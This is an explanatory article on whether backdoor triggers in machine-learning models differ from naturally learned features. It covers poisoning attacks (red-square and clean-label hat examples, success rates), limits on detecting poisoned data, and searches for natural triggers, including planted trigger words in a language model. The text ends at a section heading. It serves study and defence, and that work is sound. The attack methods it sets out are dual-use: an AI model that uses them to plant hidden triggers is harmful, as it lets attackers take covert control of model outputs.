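# Do backdoor triggers differ in kind from naturally learned features?

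## Backdoor attacks, triggers and features

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an output of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, while leaving the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs normal. The trigger can be a few pixels in the corner of a photograph, a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a text. Attackers usually insert the backdoor by tampering with the training examples, but they can also interfere with the training process or edit the finished model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) set out the standard form of the attack and focused on the risk of outsourcing training. Training a neural network takes so much computing time that many users hand the job to a cloud provider or download a model that somebody else has trained.

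Models also learn patterns that nobody planted. A classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass they stand on, and anyone who notices this can fool it by changing the background. The question is whether a backdoor trigger differs in kind from such a pattern, or only in that an attacker planted it.

### The attack step by step

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, horse and truck, with 50,000 training images. The attacker picks 500 of these (1%) at random, pastes a small red square on each and changes its label to class 0, "airplane". Because the ten classes are equally large, about 450 of the 500 images show something other than an airplane.

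The victim then trains a model on the whole collection in the ordinary way. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions match the labels. In the pictures of horses labelled "airplane", the red square is the only shared feature that goes with the label. The model therefore learns to treat the square as evidence for "airplane" that is strong enough to outweigh the presence of a horse. Once the model is in use, it still classifies a new photograph of a horse as "horse", unless the attacker pastes the square on it, in which case the model classifies it as "airplane".

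The attacker wants the trigger to work without changing the model's accuracy on clean inputs. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) writes these two aims as f(τ(x)) = t and f(x) = y, where f is the backdoored model, x a clean input with correct label y, τ(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the attacker's target. Khaddaj and colleagues call the aims effectiveness and imperceptibility. Imperceptibility here refers to the model's accuracy on clean inputs, not to whether anyone can see the trigger. The attacker needs to preserve this accuracy because, in Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user checks the delivered model on test data that the attacker has never seen and rejects it if it scores too low. That test data contains no triggers, so the user can't learn from the score how the model responds to them.

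Both aims were easy to meet. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger and ran 90 attacks, one for every way of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried it. With photographs of road signs, each of three stickers made a backdoored model read more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the ordinary model and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. Accuracy on one type of sign could fall further, though. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful buyer might notice.

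Researchers measure how well the trigger works by the attack success rate. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry define it in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* as the percentage of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. If airplanes, the target class, were included, a model that ignored the red square would still label most of them correctly, which would add almost ten points to the rate with ten equal classes. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, also reports clean accuracy and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class. In one pair of attacks by Khaddaj and colleagues, poisoning 1.5% of the training set gave a success rate of 87.9% and poisoning 5% gave 96.4%, while clean accuracy, the figure a user would check, was almost the same at 86.6% and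 86.7%.

### Wrong labels and right labels

The red-square attack is easy to notice because anyone who looks at a horse labelled "airplane" can see that the label is wrong. An attack that gives poisoned examples wrong labels is called a dirty-label attack. Turner and colleagues tested how easily this kind of attack can be detected. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images that stood for a small trusted collection, then ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images. When they inspected the 300 images whose labels the classifier rated least probable, they found more than 20 of the poisoned ones. The check missed most of the poisoned images, but a person who finds 20 plainly mislabelled pictures with the same mark in the corner will look for the rest.

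A clean-label attack avoids this by leaving every label correct. The attacker pastes the square only on pictures of airplanes. The simple version of this attack hardly works. Turner and colleagues tried each of the ten classes as the target, and even with a quarter of the target class's images poisoned, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. Their explanation is that the model can still classify these pictures correctly from the wings and fuselage, so training does little to make it rely on the square.

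Before adding the trigger, Turner and colleagues altered each image of a plane so that a classifier would find it hard but a person would still accept the label. One method used an image generator to blend the picture part of the way towards another class. The other used adversarial perturbations, small calculated changes to the pixels that push a classifier towards a wrong answer. The perturbations worked better. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that a blended image is only washed out, whereas a perturbed one contains signals that point to another class, and the model has to learn to let the trigger override them. The trigger must also override such signals when the attacker later pastes it on a clear image of a horse. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), a later version of the work, uses the term label-consistency for the requirement that every inserted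 input fit its label.

Backdoor attacks were less successful when the poisoned examples were correctly labelled. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, Khaddaj and colleagues' clean-label attacks had a success rate of 58.6% with adversarial perturbations and 26.1% without, compared with 96.4% and 99.2% for their two dirty-label attacks. The clean-label attacks still implanted a working trigger, so the mislabelled horses are a sign of only one way of planting a trigger. A defender who looks only for mislabelled examples can miss triggers planted with correctly labelled ones.

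### Features and spurious correlations

In machine learning, a feature is a function of the input that a model can use to predict. Khaddaj and colleagues use the simplest form, a function φ that returns 1 if some property is present in the input and 0 if it is absent. For an image, the property might be cat ears, grass or a red square. The 500 images with the red square are that feature's support, and its strength is how much training on one more such image would shift the model's output on the others.

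The definition doesn't depend on whether the property means anything to a person or how it got into the data, so every trigger counts as a feature. This was already implicit in the first account of the attack, in 2017, where Gu and colleagues wrote the trigger as a function from inputs to 0 or 1. They also observed that people build neural networks to recognise some property of an input and treat inputs with that property specially.

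Defining a feature as any yes-or-no test on an image does not settle whether triggers differ in kind from naturally learned features. The definition includes even "the top left pixel is darker than the one next to it", and triggers might still form a recognisable group within such a broad class. Khaddaj and colleagues concede in a footnote that one would really want to restrict φ to some set of "valid" features. They add that their results would need only minor changes, but they do not say how to choose that set.

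The yes-or-no form can at least cover triggers far more complex than a square. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a United States intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, describes triggers that work only on objects of one class, only at one spot in the image or only in one colour, and others that tint the whole picture like a photo filter. Each is still a single yes-or-no test with a longer description, such as "a red polygon on the lower left of a stop sign".

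Some features predict well in the training data and badly elsewhere, and their correlation with the label is usually called spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious, yet the brightness of the night is still a decent guide to the tide. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term for a link between a pattern and a label that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain that such links are a problem because they tend to change when the data change.

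The textbook case is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photos show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so the model relies on the background and mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. In another case, a model trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place beside the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so the model could use it to predict how common pneumonia was at each hospital without using the part of the image that showed the lungs.

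Bell and Wang examined 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few used a causal definition. Instead, the papers judged a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, carries over to new data, resembles what a human would use, or does harm. Bell and Wang conclude that no fixed statistical property makes a correlation undesirable, and that the judgement depends partly on what the developer wanted the model to learn.

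The red square fits the working definition because it always appears with the label "airplane" in the poisoned training set, but after deployment it appears on whatever the attacker pastes it on. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) treats backdoors and spurious correlations as two sources of the same kind of failure. Its examples of spurious features found in ordinary data are object backgrounds, hair colour and coloured patches, and a coloured patch could be mistaken for a trigger. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which covers models that process computer programs, uses "natural backdoors" for patterns that work like triggers in models trained on clean but biased data. It says these differ from planted backdoors in that nobody put them there on purpose.

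### Three places where a difference could lie

That last distinction concerns how the pattern got there. A claim that triggers are "different in kind" could equally be about the pattern's origin, the training data, or the trained model, and people who disagree over the claim are not always disagreeing about the same thing.

Poisoned training examples might carry a statistical mark that examples of ordinary features lack, and that a procedure could find from the data alone. Wrong labels on images of horses are one such mark, but clean-label attacks remove it by leaving the labels correct. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no general mark exists.

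In the trained model, a trigger would differ in kind from features such as cat ears or grass if the network represented it, or computed with it, in a way that it does not use for them. Gu and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this in their road-sign models. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer, the final stage of image processing before classification, were active only when the sticker was present. But they compared signs with the sticker to signs without it. To show a difference in kind, they would have needed to compare the sticker with an ordinary feature, such as the outline of a stop sign, and find no neurons that are active only when the outline is present.

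*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) sets up a more careful comparison for language models. It crosses two models, one clean and one poisoned, with two inputs, one plain and one triggered, and measures in all four cases how far the model leans towards the attacker's label over the original one. The total shift, from the clean model on the plain input to the poisoned model on the triggered input, then splits into three parts:

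- the trigger effect, which is what adding the trigger does to the clean model;
- the weight effect, which is what the poisoned weights do to a plain input;
- the interaction, which is whatever appears only when trigger and poisoned weights come together.

The effect of a planted red square should appear almost entirely in the interaction, since a clean model should barely respond to the square. If a pattern already sways the clean model, that influence would appear in the trigger effect. This separation helps identify what the poisoning added, but it requires a clean model for comparison, which someone who has bought a single finished model does not have. A large interaction would also show only that the poisoned model acquired a response to the square, not whether that response works differently from its response to grass.

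The origin of the pattern covers who chose it, why, and who knows about it. In the attack that Gu and colleagues describe, the trigger is a secret property that the attacker chose in order to exploit it, whereas nobody chose the grass behind the cows. Reese and colleagues, who call a backdoor a "trojan", prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" in one part of their report because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

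An answer in one of these places does not settle the others. Suppose an aviation museum stamps a red square in the corner of every photograph it publishes, and some of its airplane photographs end up in a training set. If the museum used no stamp and a clean-label attacker added identical squares to the same photographs, the two training sets would match pixel for pixel. The same training run on either set would produce the same model, so nobody could tell the cases apart by inspecting the data or the network. They would still differ in intent, because the attacker plans to use the square, while nobody in the museum's case knows that it affects the model.

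Either the training data or the model can also be abnormal while the other is normal. Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to set the weights by hand, so the model may contain a backdoor even though its training data is clean. In the red-square attack, anyone who looks at the training data can see horses labelled "airplane", but the network trained on them may process the square just as it processes wings.

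## Why a training set alone cannot show whether a pattern was planted

Many defenses against backdoor attacks search the training data for outliers, examples unlike the rest, and remove them. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how to draw sound conclusions from partly corrupted data. In the usual setting, as Khaddaj and colleagues describe it, most of the data comes from a distribution the statistician knows, and an adversary chooses the rest. The statistician tries to find the adversary's points, or at least to reach a good answer despite them.

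This is possible because the statistician knows the distribution. Suppose a thermometer that errs by about a tenth of a degree takes 1,000 readings in a room at 20 degrees. If ten of the readings are 35, they did not come from that thermometer, and the statistician can discard them without knowing who wrote them down. An adversary who wants to avoid notice has to write values the thermometer could have produced, such as 20.2. Ten of those shift the average by only 0.002 degrees, so tampering that is hard to see does almost no harm.

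This does not apply to photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that researchers have almost no formal description of how image datasets are distributed. Nobody knows the probability that a photograph of a cat includes a hat, so nobody can calculate that such a photograph is too improbable to be genuine. A poisoned photograph can also look ordinary and still help plant the backdoor.

### Hats and tennis balls

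Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result was very sensitive to hats and most often classified images containing them as "cat". The hat therefore worked as a trigger, although every poisoned image showed a cat, had the correct label and contained an object that cats sometimes wear. They ask whether this should count as a backdoor attack, since nothing about the hat sets it apart from fur or whiskers.

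Khaddaj and colleagues call the images with pasted hats "at least somewhat" realistic and suggest in a footnote that more careful editing, or an image generator, could make them look unmodified even to a person. The experiment shows that a trigger can be something that belongs in the picture, though someone might still have been able to find these particular hats, for example by looking for the edges of the pasted region.

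In a second case, Khaddaj and colleagues left the training data unaltered. Most photographs in ImageNet's "tennis ball" category contain a small yellow ball, and placing a small yellow circle on photographs of other things reliably pushed the model towards "tennis ball". They also cite an earlier finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to predict "deer". In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) report further natural triggers, which are patterns linked to labels in unpoisoned ImageNet that change the predictions of several kinds of model.

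An attacker can plant a trigger that looks like an ordinary feature, as in the hat example, and an ordinary feature can already act as a trigger, as the tennis ball does. A defender who finds a pattern that changes predictions therefore does not yet have evidence of tampering.

### Two histories with the same result

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from these examples and give no proof, but their reasoning can be made exact. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images includes 100 of cats in hats. Photographers may have happened to take those 100 pictures, and whoever assembled the collection included them. Or an attacker may have pasted hats onto 100 pictures of bareheaded cats. If the attacker edits well enough, both histories can produce identical files.

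A detector is a procedure that takes a training set and returns "poisoned" or "clean". If the same files could arise with or without someone planting the pattern, a detector that doesn't use random numbers gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A detector that uses random numbers returns "poisoned" with the same probability in both. Training is also unaffected by how the pattern got into the files, as in the example of the museum's stamped photographs.

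In practice each history could produce many different training sets, some more probable than others. Let P be the probability distribution over the training sets that the photographers might produce, and Q the distribution over those that the attacker might produce. Let A stand for all the training sets on which a given detector returns "poisoned". Its detection rate is then Q(A), the probability of an alarm when there was an attack, and its false-alarm rate is P(A). The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one group of training sets. Since A is one such group,

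detection rate − false-alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove the same result in terms of error probability. If attack and no attack are equally likely, a detector's error probability is at least ½ − ½ TV(P, Q). They add that the best possible detector, which compares how probable the data would be with and without the attack, reaches this limit.

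The distance ranges from 0 to 1. When it is 0, a detector that catches 90% of attacks also flags 90% of untouched training sets, so it does no better than flagging 90% of training sets at random.

In the cat example, the other 49,900 images come from the same source in both histories, so any difference can only come from the 100 pictures with hats. Let d be the total variation distance between the distribution of a photographed hat picture and that of a pasted one. If the pictures are independent, the distance between the two kinds of training set is at most 1 − (1 − d)¹⁰⁰, which is never more than 100d. Pichler and colleagues give a bound like the simpler 100d, proportional to the expected number of poisoned examples.

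Suppose the attacker's software is perfect except that one pasted hat in 1,000 has a shadow that no real photograph would have. Then d is 0.001, and the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate can't exceed about 9.5 percentage points. A detector that raises false alarms on 5% of clean training sets would catch at most 14.5% of attacks. If one hat in 100 has the flaw, the limit rises to about 63 points, and a detector that looks for such shadows reaches it. Small mistakes add up over 100 images, so the argument holds only for an attacker who edits very well or uses real photographs.

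This calculation assumes 100 cats in hats in both histories. If an untampered collection of this size would normally include about five, then 100 is evidence of an attack. But the defender has to know the normal number, and the training set doesn't contain it. If both histories are equally likely to produce the data, a defender who believed beforehand that one training set in 1,000 contains a planted trigger should still put the chance at one in 1,000 after studying this one.

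### Detecting every possible attack

Pichler and colleagues also ask whether a single detector could work against every attack. They give the detector the training set and the exact clean distribution, which is more than a real defender would have, and withhold only the attacker's method. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every such detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it does no better than random guessing. The result also covers a defender who has only a trained model and some clean samples, however many, because that defender has less information.

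When the number of possible examples is finite, universal detection is possible in principle but needs an enormous training set. For large collections of possible examples, the minimum size N that Pichler and colleagues derive is approximately

N ≈ √(β · |X| · ln(1/2α)).

Here |X| is the number of possible examples, α is the error rate the defender will accept, and β sets how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for no restriction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 levels, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. The square root of that number has about 3,700 digits, while the training set has 50,000 images. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is infeasible for all but the smallest tables of data.

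A simple attack shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that all images are equally probable in clean data and that the attacker secretly picks a random tenth of them and draws poisoned examples only from that tenth. Someone with the secret list would notice that too many examples are on it. To anyone else, the poisoned examples look like random draws from all images. Only repeated images would reveal the smaller pool, and repeats become likely only once the number of draws approaches the square root of the pool's size. The same arithmetic gives a group of 23 people an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

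This attack might accomplish nothing. Pichler and colleagues count any replacement of clean examples with examples from a sufficiently different distribution as an attack, whether or not the model learns to respond to a trigger. A real attacker needs the poisoned examples to share something a model can learn, and a detector may be able to learn it too. The theorem is therefore better evidence about universal detectors than about working backdoors. The hats are better evidence about working backdoors because they did change the model's answers.

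Pichler and colleagues limit their claim to this. They say detection can succeed in specific scenarios and cite published methods that succeed. They also complain that almost all defenses are tested only on backdoored models, without a false-alarm rate for clean ones. That omission matters because of the inequality above. A detector that always returns "poisoned" has a detection rate of 100%.

### What follows for real attacks

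The two-histories argument shows that no detector works without some assumption about the clean data or the attack. It supports the stronger claim, that detectors cannot find the backdoor attacks people really carry out, only for attacks that closely match something an honest source could have produced.

Khaddaj and colleagues write in their abstract that triggers are indistinguishable from natural features "without structural information about the training data distribution". They are less careful in their conclusion, where they omit this condition and call triggers "fundamentally indistinguishable from existing features in the dataset". They can't mean this unconditional claim, because in the same paper they build a detector that finds poisoned examples by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

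A sceptic might say that the weak claim is a truism. Machine learning's "no-free-lunch" theorems show that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning labels. Nobody gave up machine learning because of these theorems, since the average includes countless worlds in which labels are pure noise, unlike the real world. Pichler and colleagues describe their result as a no-free-lunch theorem, and the secret-list attack seems artificial in the same way.

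The hats are harder to dismiss because both histories are plausible. People do photograph cats in hats, and an attacker could paste hats on cats. A defender can't rule out either history by assuming that the world is reasonably orderly. The weak claim is also useful in practice, because it gives buyers of any detector a reason to ask what assumptions it relies on and whether an attacker could violate them. Khaddaj and colleagues examine the existing defenses this way and find an assumption behind each.

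Still, the argument depends on how plausible an innocent explanation is. The red square could have an innocent origin if, say, a museum stamped its photographs. Such things happen, but a defender who finds a red square on 500 unrelated pictures would be right to think an attack more likely.

#### Labels that contradict the picture

The mislabelled horses and trucks in the red-square attack are further evidence against an innocent explanation. If annotators normally mislabel one picture in 100, 500 pictures should include about five mistakes, so 450 pictures wrongly given the same label are not an accident.

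The usual reply is correct that knowing what horses look like is itself an assumption about clean data, so the objection does not refute the weak claim. But the objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the defender doesn't need outside knowledge of animals. About 4,950 correctly labelled horses remain in the training set, and a model can learn from them what a horse looks like. The defender has to make only the fairly modest assumptions that most labels are right and that a small mark in the corner does not change what a picture shows.

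Even the assumption about small marks fails in some tasks. On many European roads, a diagonal bar across a speed-limit sign means that the limit has ended. In a film review, the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Small patterns that override everything around them are normal in such data, and a detector that removed every example containing one would damage the model. The assumption is safe for photographs of animals and vehicles, and the strong claim is wrong about dirty-label attacks on them. In clean-label attacks, including the hats, the defender has no contradiction to look for.

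#### Records of where the data came from

A planted pattern and a natural one can produce the same training files, but evidence outside the training set can distinguish them. A curator might have the original photographs, a log of who uploaded each file, or each file's checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. If 100 files no longer match their checksums and all 100 show hats, the curator has found the attack without any theory of what cats look like.

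Using records of what happened to the training set is the most effective answer to the two-histories argument, but it does not refute it. The detector's input is now the training set and the records together, so the bound depends on the distance between the two histories measured over both. That distance can be close to 1 even if the training sets are identical. The additional information that Pichler and colleagues consider gives the detector more knowledge of what clean or poisoned data looks like in general, not of what happened to this particular training set.

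Records can also fail to show that a pattern was planted. An attacker could buy some hats, photograph 100 real cats wearing them and upload the unedited pictures with correct labels. Every checksum would match. The log would show that all the hat pictures came from one account, unless the attacker used several. The number is realistic for a large collection, since Khaddaj and colleagues cite work showing that about 100 poisoned examples can be enough to attack a dataset gathered from the web.

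How much the records matter depends on what the defender wants. An investigator needs them to find out whether somebody committed a crime. An engineer who wants a model that no pasted hat can fool has the same problem whether or not somebody planted the pattern, because the same training set gives the same vulnerable model. In the tennis ball example, perfect records would show that nobody had tampered with anything, but the yellow circle would still fool the model.

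### Is a trigger by definition a spurious feature?

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* that a trigger is "precisely a spurious feature", and they derive this from a formal definition of the attack.

In their definition, X is a clean input, Y its label and Z the trigger, with Z = 0 meaning that there is none. With some probability p, a training example is clean. Otherwise the attacker takes an input, inserts a trigger and gives the example the target label y_t. In dirty-label and clean-label attacks alike, every example with an inserted trigger has the target label, so in the poisoned environment e_p,

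P(Y = y_t | Z ≠ 0, e_p) = 1.

The trigger should have no bearing on the true label in the real environment e_r, where people use the model. If an attacker pastes the red square on random pictures from ten equally common classes, the probability that a picture with the square really shows an airplane is 0.1. In the poisoned data, the probability of the label "airplane" given the square is 1. This difference makes the trigger a spurious feature by the usual machine-learning definition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a few attacks do not fit their definition of a backdoor attack.

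Others had drawn the connection more loosely. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) used it to design a defense and credited Manoj and Blum with briefly mentioning it in 2021. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treated triggers as features that an adversary adds to the input, introducing spurious correlations with the target.

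The formal version can't help a detector that has only the training set, because Z records whether somebody inserted a trigger, not whether the pattern appears in the picture. Z is 0 for a photograph of a cat that really wore a hat, but not for an identical picture with the hat pasted in. The training set contains only the finished pictures and doesn't record Z. Liu and colleagues' definition therefore depends on the pattern's origin, which the data may not reveal, according to the two-histories argument.

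The other reason is that a pattern is spurious only if it fails where people will use the model, and the training set can't show whether it will. Suppose the photographers' 100 cats came from a website for dressed-up pets, and the model will sort new photographs from that site. A hat may still be a good sign of a cat there, and removing the 100 pictures would then make the model worse. But on a site where everyone wears hats, a model trained on the same pictures would label almost everything a cat.

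Liu and colleagues hope that methods for handling spurious correlations could also defend against backdoors. Many of the methods they review need either training data from several environments, so that an algorithm can keep the features whose relation to the label stays the same, or someone to name the spurious feature in advance. A defender with one poisoned training set and an unknown trigger has neither. When such methods work, they rely on additional information or assumptions, as the weak claim implies.

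Equating triggers with spurious features also works better for planted triggers than for natural ones. Antlers are good evidence that an animal is a deer, and a small yellow ball in a photograph is often a tennis ball. Neither is spurious in the usual sense, as grass is when a model uses it to recognize cows. They become misleading only when somebody pastes them where they don't belong. One could call them spurious once that happens, but the term would then cover any feature an attacker can paste, and would no longer separate the features a model should use from those it should ignore.

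## Working triggers in models trained on clean data

The antlers that push a model towards "deer" and the yellow circle that pushes it towards "tennis ball" are single cases, so they don't show how common natural triggers are. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural triggers in 56 published models trained by other people. Forty were image classifiers, 14 were text classifiers and two analysed computer programs. They found at least one trigger in every model.

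Nobody can verify that the public datasets used to train these models contain no poisoned examples. But Tao and colleagues picked most of their target classes at random and still found triggers. An attacker would have had to poison many classes in several datasets to produce that result.

### What counts as a natural trigger

Tao and colleagues wanted a definition that fits planted and natural triggers alike, so theirs leaves out how the trigger got there. It has four conditions. The first two are the attacker's usual aims, accuracy on ordinary inputs and the target answer after some change to the input, g. The same change must work on most inputs, so that the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new one each time. And the change must not alter the answer a person would give. One inequality covers both middle conditions, which leaves three:

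- E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ η
- E[L(f(g(x)), t)] ≤ τ
- E[L(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x))] ≤ γ

As before, f is the model, x an input, y its correct label and t the target. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer moves away from the desired answer, and E is the average over inputs. The function f_h gives a person's classification, and η, τ and γ are small thresholds.

Anyone with the model and some test images can check the first two inequalities. The third needs human judgment, which a computer search can't get for every candidate. Tao and colleagues therefore require instead that the changed input stay within a distance β of the original. For a patch, the distance is the number of changed pixels. For a photo filter, it is the difference between style measurements of the two images. They took the limits from published attacks, so a natural trigger qualifies if it changes the input no more than a planted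 trigger of the same type.

This substitution affects their results. One published attack replaces half of an image with half of another, so natural triggers of this type can also cover half the image. These triggers worked on 99.95% of test images, averaged over 20 CIFAR-10 models, which Tao and colleagues call unsurprising. A person shown half an airplane joined to half a car might not answer "car". In that case, the trigger meets the distance limit but fails the condition that the limit stands in for.

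The appeal to human judgement also means that a natural trigger depends on people as well as the model, since it is a feature that affects the model's output when people think it should not. For a sticker on a stop sign, people are clearly right. For models that analyse computer programs, it is less obvious what "a person's classification" refers to, and a better test would be whether the altered program still does the same thing.

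### How the search works

For a patch, Tao and colleagues write the altered image as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask m says how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it completely), and δ holds the replacement colours. The search starts with some m and δ, applies them to a few hundred images (300 for ImageNet models, 100 for CIFAR-10 models) and measures how far the model's answers are from the target. It then adjusts m and δ to reduce that distance, over and over. This is ordinary training with the roles reversed, since the model's weights stay fixed and the input changes.

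Without a limit on size, the search could simply cover the whole picture. The quantity it minimises therefore includes a penalty:

L(f(x′), t) + λ · k · (size / β)ᵇ.

The constants λ and k set the weight of the penalty, and b is greater than 1. If b were 4, halving a patch from the maximum permitted size would divide its penalty by 16, and doubling it from that maximum would multiply the penalty by 16.

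Other triggers need other forms of g. Some planted triggers change place and pattern from one image to the next, so the search has to find two functions that calculate m and δ from the image. For filters and other changes to the whole picture, one network turns the image into a list of features, an adjustable layer alters them, and a second network turns them back into an image. Tao and colleagues first ran these searches on models with planted triggers and mostly recovered patterns that looked like the planted ones.

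### What the searches found

The clearest result comes from VGG16, an image classifier that Tao and colleagues downloaded from the official site of the machine-learning library PyTorch. They found a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, that made the model assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch they compare it with covers 4.6% of the image.

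On the 20 CIFAR-10 models, Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes for each type of trigger and reported the highest success rate for each model. Patches averaged 88.3%, colour changes that imitate sunrise 89.8%, and photo filters 68.0%. These rates include images already in the target class, so a trigger with no effect would score around 10%. Triggers that slightly warp the image averaged only 31.5%, and Tao and colleagues conclude that this planted attack has no natural counterpart.

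They also tried altering the frequencies that make up an image, meaning its coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. None of the attacks they had collected used this type of change. The search found triggers of this kind too, with an average success rate of 89.4% across 20 models. These triggers look like raindrops or ripples on water in the altered images.

Tao and colleagues count 315 natural triggers in the 56 models. They also ran three existing model scanners on the downloaded image models, which found 24, 53 and 65. Much of the gap reflects Tao and colleagues' broader definition of a trigger, since their search covered four classes of trigger and the scanners found only patches. The total also depends on how many target classes and trigger types they tried, so it is not an estimate of how many natural triggers a model has.

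#### Words that reverse a review

Tao and colleagues found that inserting the word "tomatoes" into film reviews changed whether a model classified them as positive or negative in 90% of tests. For example, the model classified an enthusiastic review as negative once the word was added. Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", made the model classify a complaint about a clumsy film as positive when placed in front of it. All 14 text models had a trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time.

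These were fairly small classifiers with two or four possible answers. There is much less evidence for large language models, which write free text. The final report of the United States intelligence programme on backdoor detection has a chapter on natural triggers in large language models, but its experiments use planted ones. In one experiment, the researchers planted the trigger word "thick" in one copy of Gemma-2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and "seriously" in another. Each copy gave its own trigger word more attention (the weight a model puts on one word when processing others) than the clean model or the other copy did. The test, which used five prompts for each word, shows how planting changes a model's response to a word, but the researchers did not look for a natural trigger to compare.

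#### Evidence that natural triggers are weaker

Other searches found weaker triggers in clean models. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) describes a way to recover the pattern a model most strongly connects with each class. Small patterns recovered from a backdoored model were highly predictive on that model, while patterns of the same size from a clean ResNet-50 had almost no predictive power. Patterns from the clean model transferred to the backdoored one, but not the reverse, as one would expect if the backdoored model had learned the ordinary features plus one more.

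Both results can be right. A search that finds no trigger shows only that its method found none of that size, and Tao and colleagues used a different method. Still, the same search gave different results on the clean and backdoored models, which suggests that a planted trigger can be much stronger than anything of equal size in a clean model.

The American programme's researchers ran a similar comparison on traffic-sign classifiers, some clean and some poisoned. They searched for patches of three sizes, both on the sign itself and in the corner of the picture. As expected, large patches worked well on almost every model, because a big enough patch in effect becomes the main sign in the picture. For the smallest corner patches, 16 pixels wide in a 256-pixel-wide picture, the typical success rate was below 20%, although a few models were much more vulnerable.

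On some poisoned models, the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those patches, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool. The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses can be serious but are less severe than planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost every time. They also tested whether covering part of a sign was enough, using patches of plain black, random noise and unfamiliar signs. Small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs rarely worked. Black ones sometimes did, but the calculated patches always worked best, so the content of the patch matters.

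### Where natural triggers come from

Tao and colleagues attribute these triggers more to the training data than to the network's design or the training procedure. Their main evidence is that triggers carry over between models. They built four triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tested them on models with different designs. Most of these tests had success rates above 70%. One trigger, a change of style, worked only about half the time on three of the new models.

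Triggers built on two models from the same family of network designs usually worked better on models in that family than on others. Tao and colleagues also retrained one model from scratch several times, changing one setting at a time. Training on smaller batches of images lowered the success rates by about 20%, but the triggers still worked on roughly half of the images or more.

This shows that the triggers don't depend on chance details of one training run. It is only indirect evidence about the effect of the data, because all the models in the test learned from the same dataset. To separate that effect from tendencies that image classifiers share, one could train the same model design on different datasets and see whether the triggers change.

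Mandal and colleagues instead start with the images and labels in ImageNet. With so many possible patterns, some will be linked to a label by chance. If someone tested 1,000 patterns against 1,000 classes, and each pair had a 1% chance of looking related by luck, about 10,000 false links would turn up. Mandal and colleagues use statistical controls to discard these random correlations, then add the remaining patterns to images to see how models respond. The patterns worked across different network designs. They changed predictions in the expected direction and affected the intended class more specifically than general damage to the image did.

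Mandal and colleagues stress that earlier methods found such patterns by optimising against a model, whereas they derived theirs from the statistics of the dataset. Their patterns are therefore more direct evidence that the data is responsible. But these patterns shift predictions towards a class, which is a weaker effect than the VGG16 patch's, which sends nearly every image to one class. The finding therefore doesn't show that dataset statistics explain triggers as powerful as that patch.

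#### Jeans, fences and doormats

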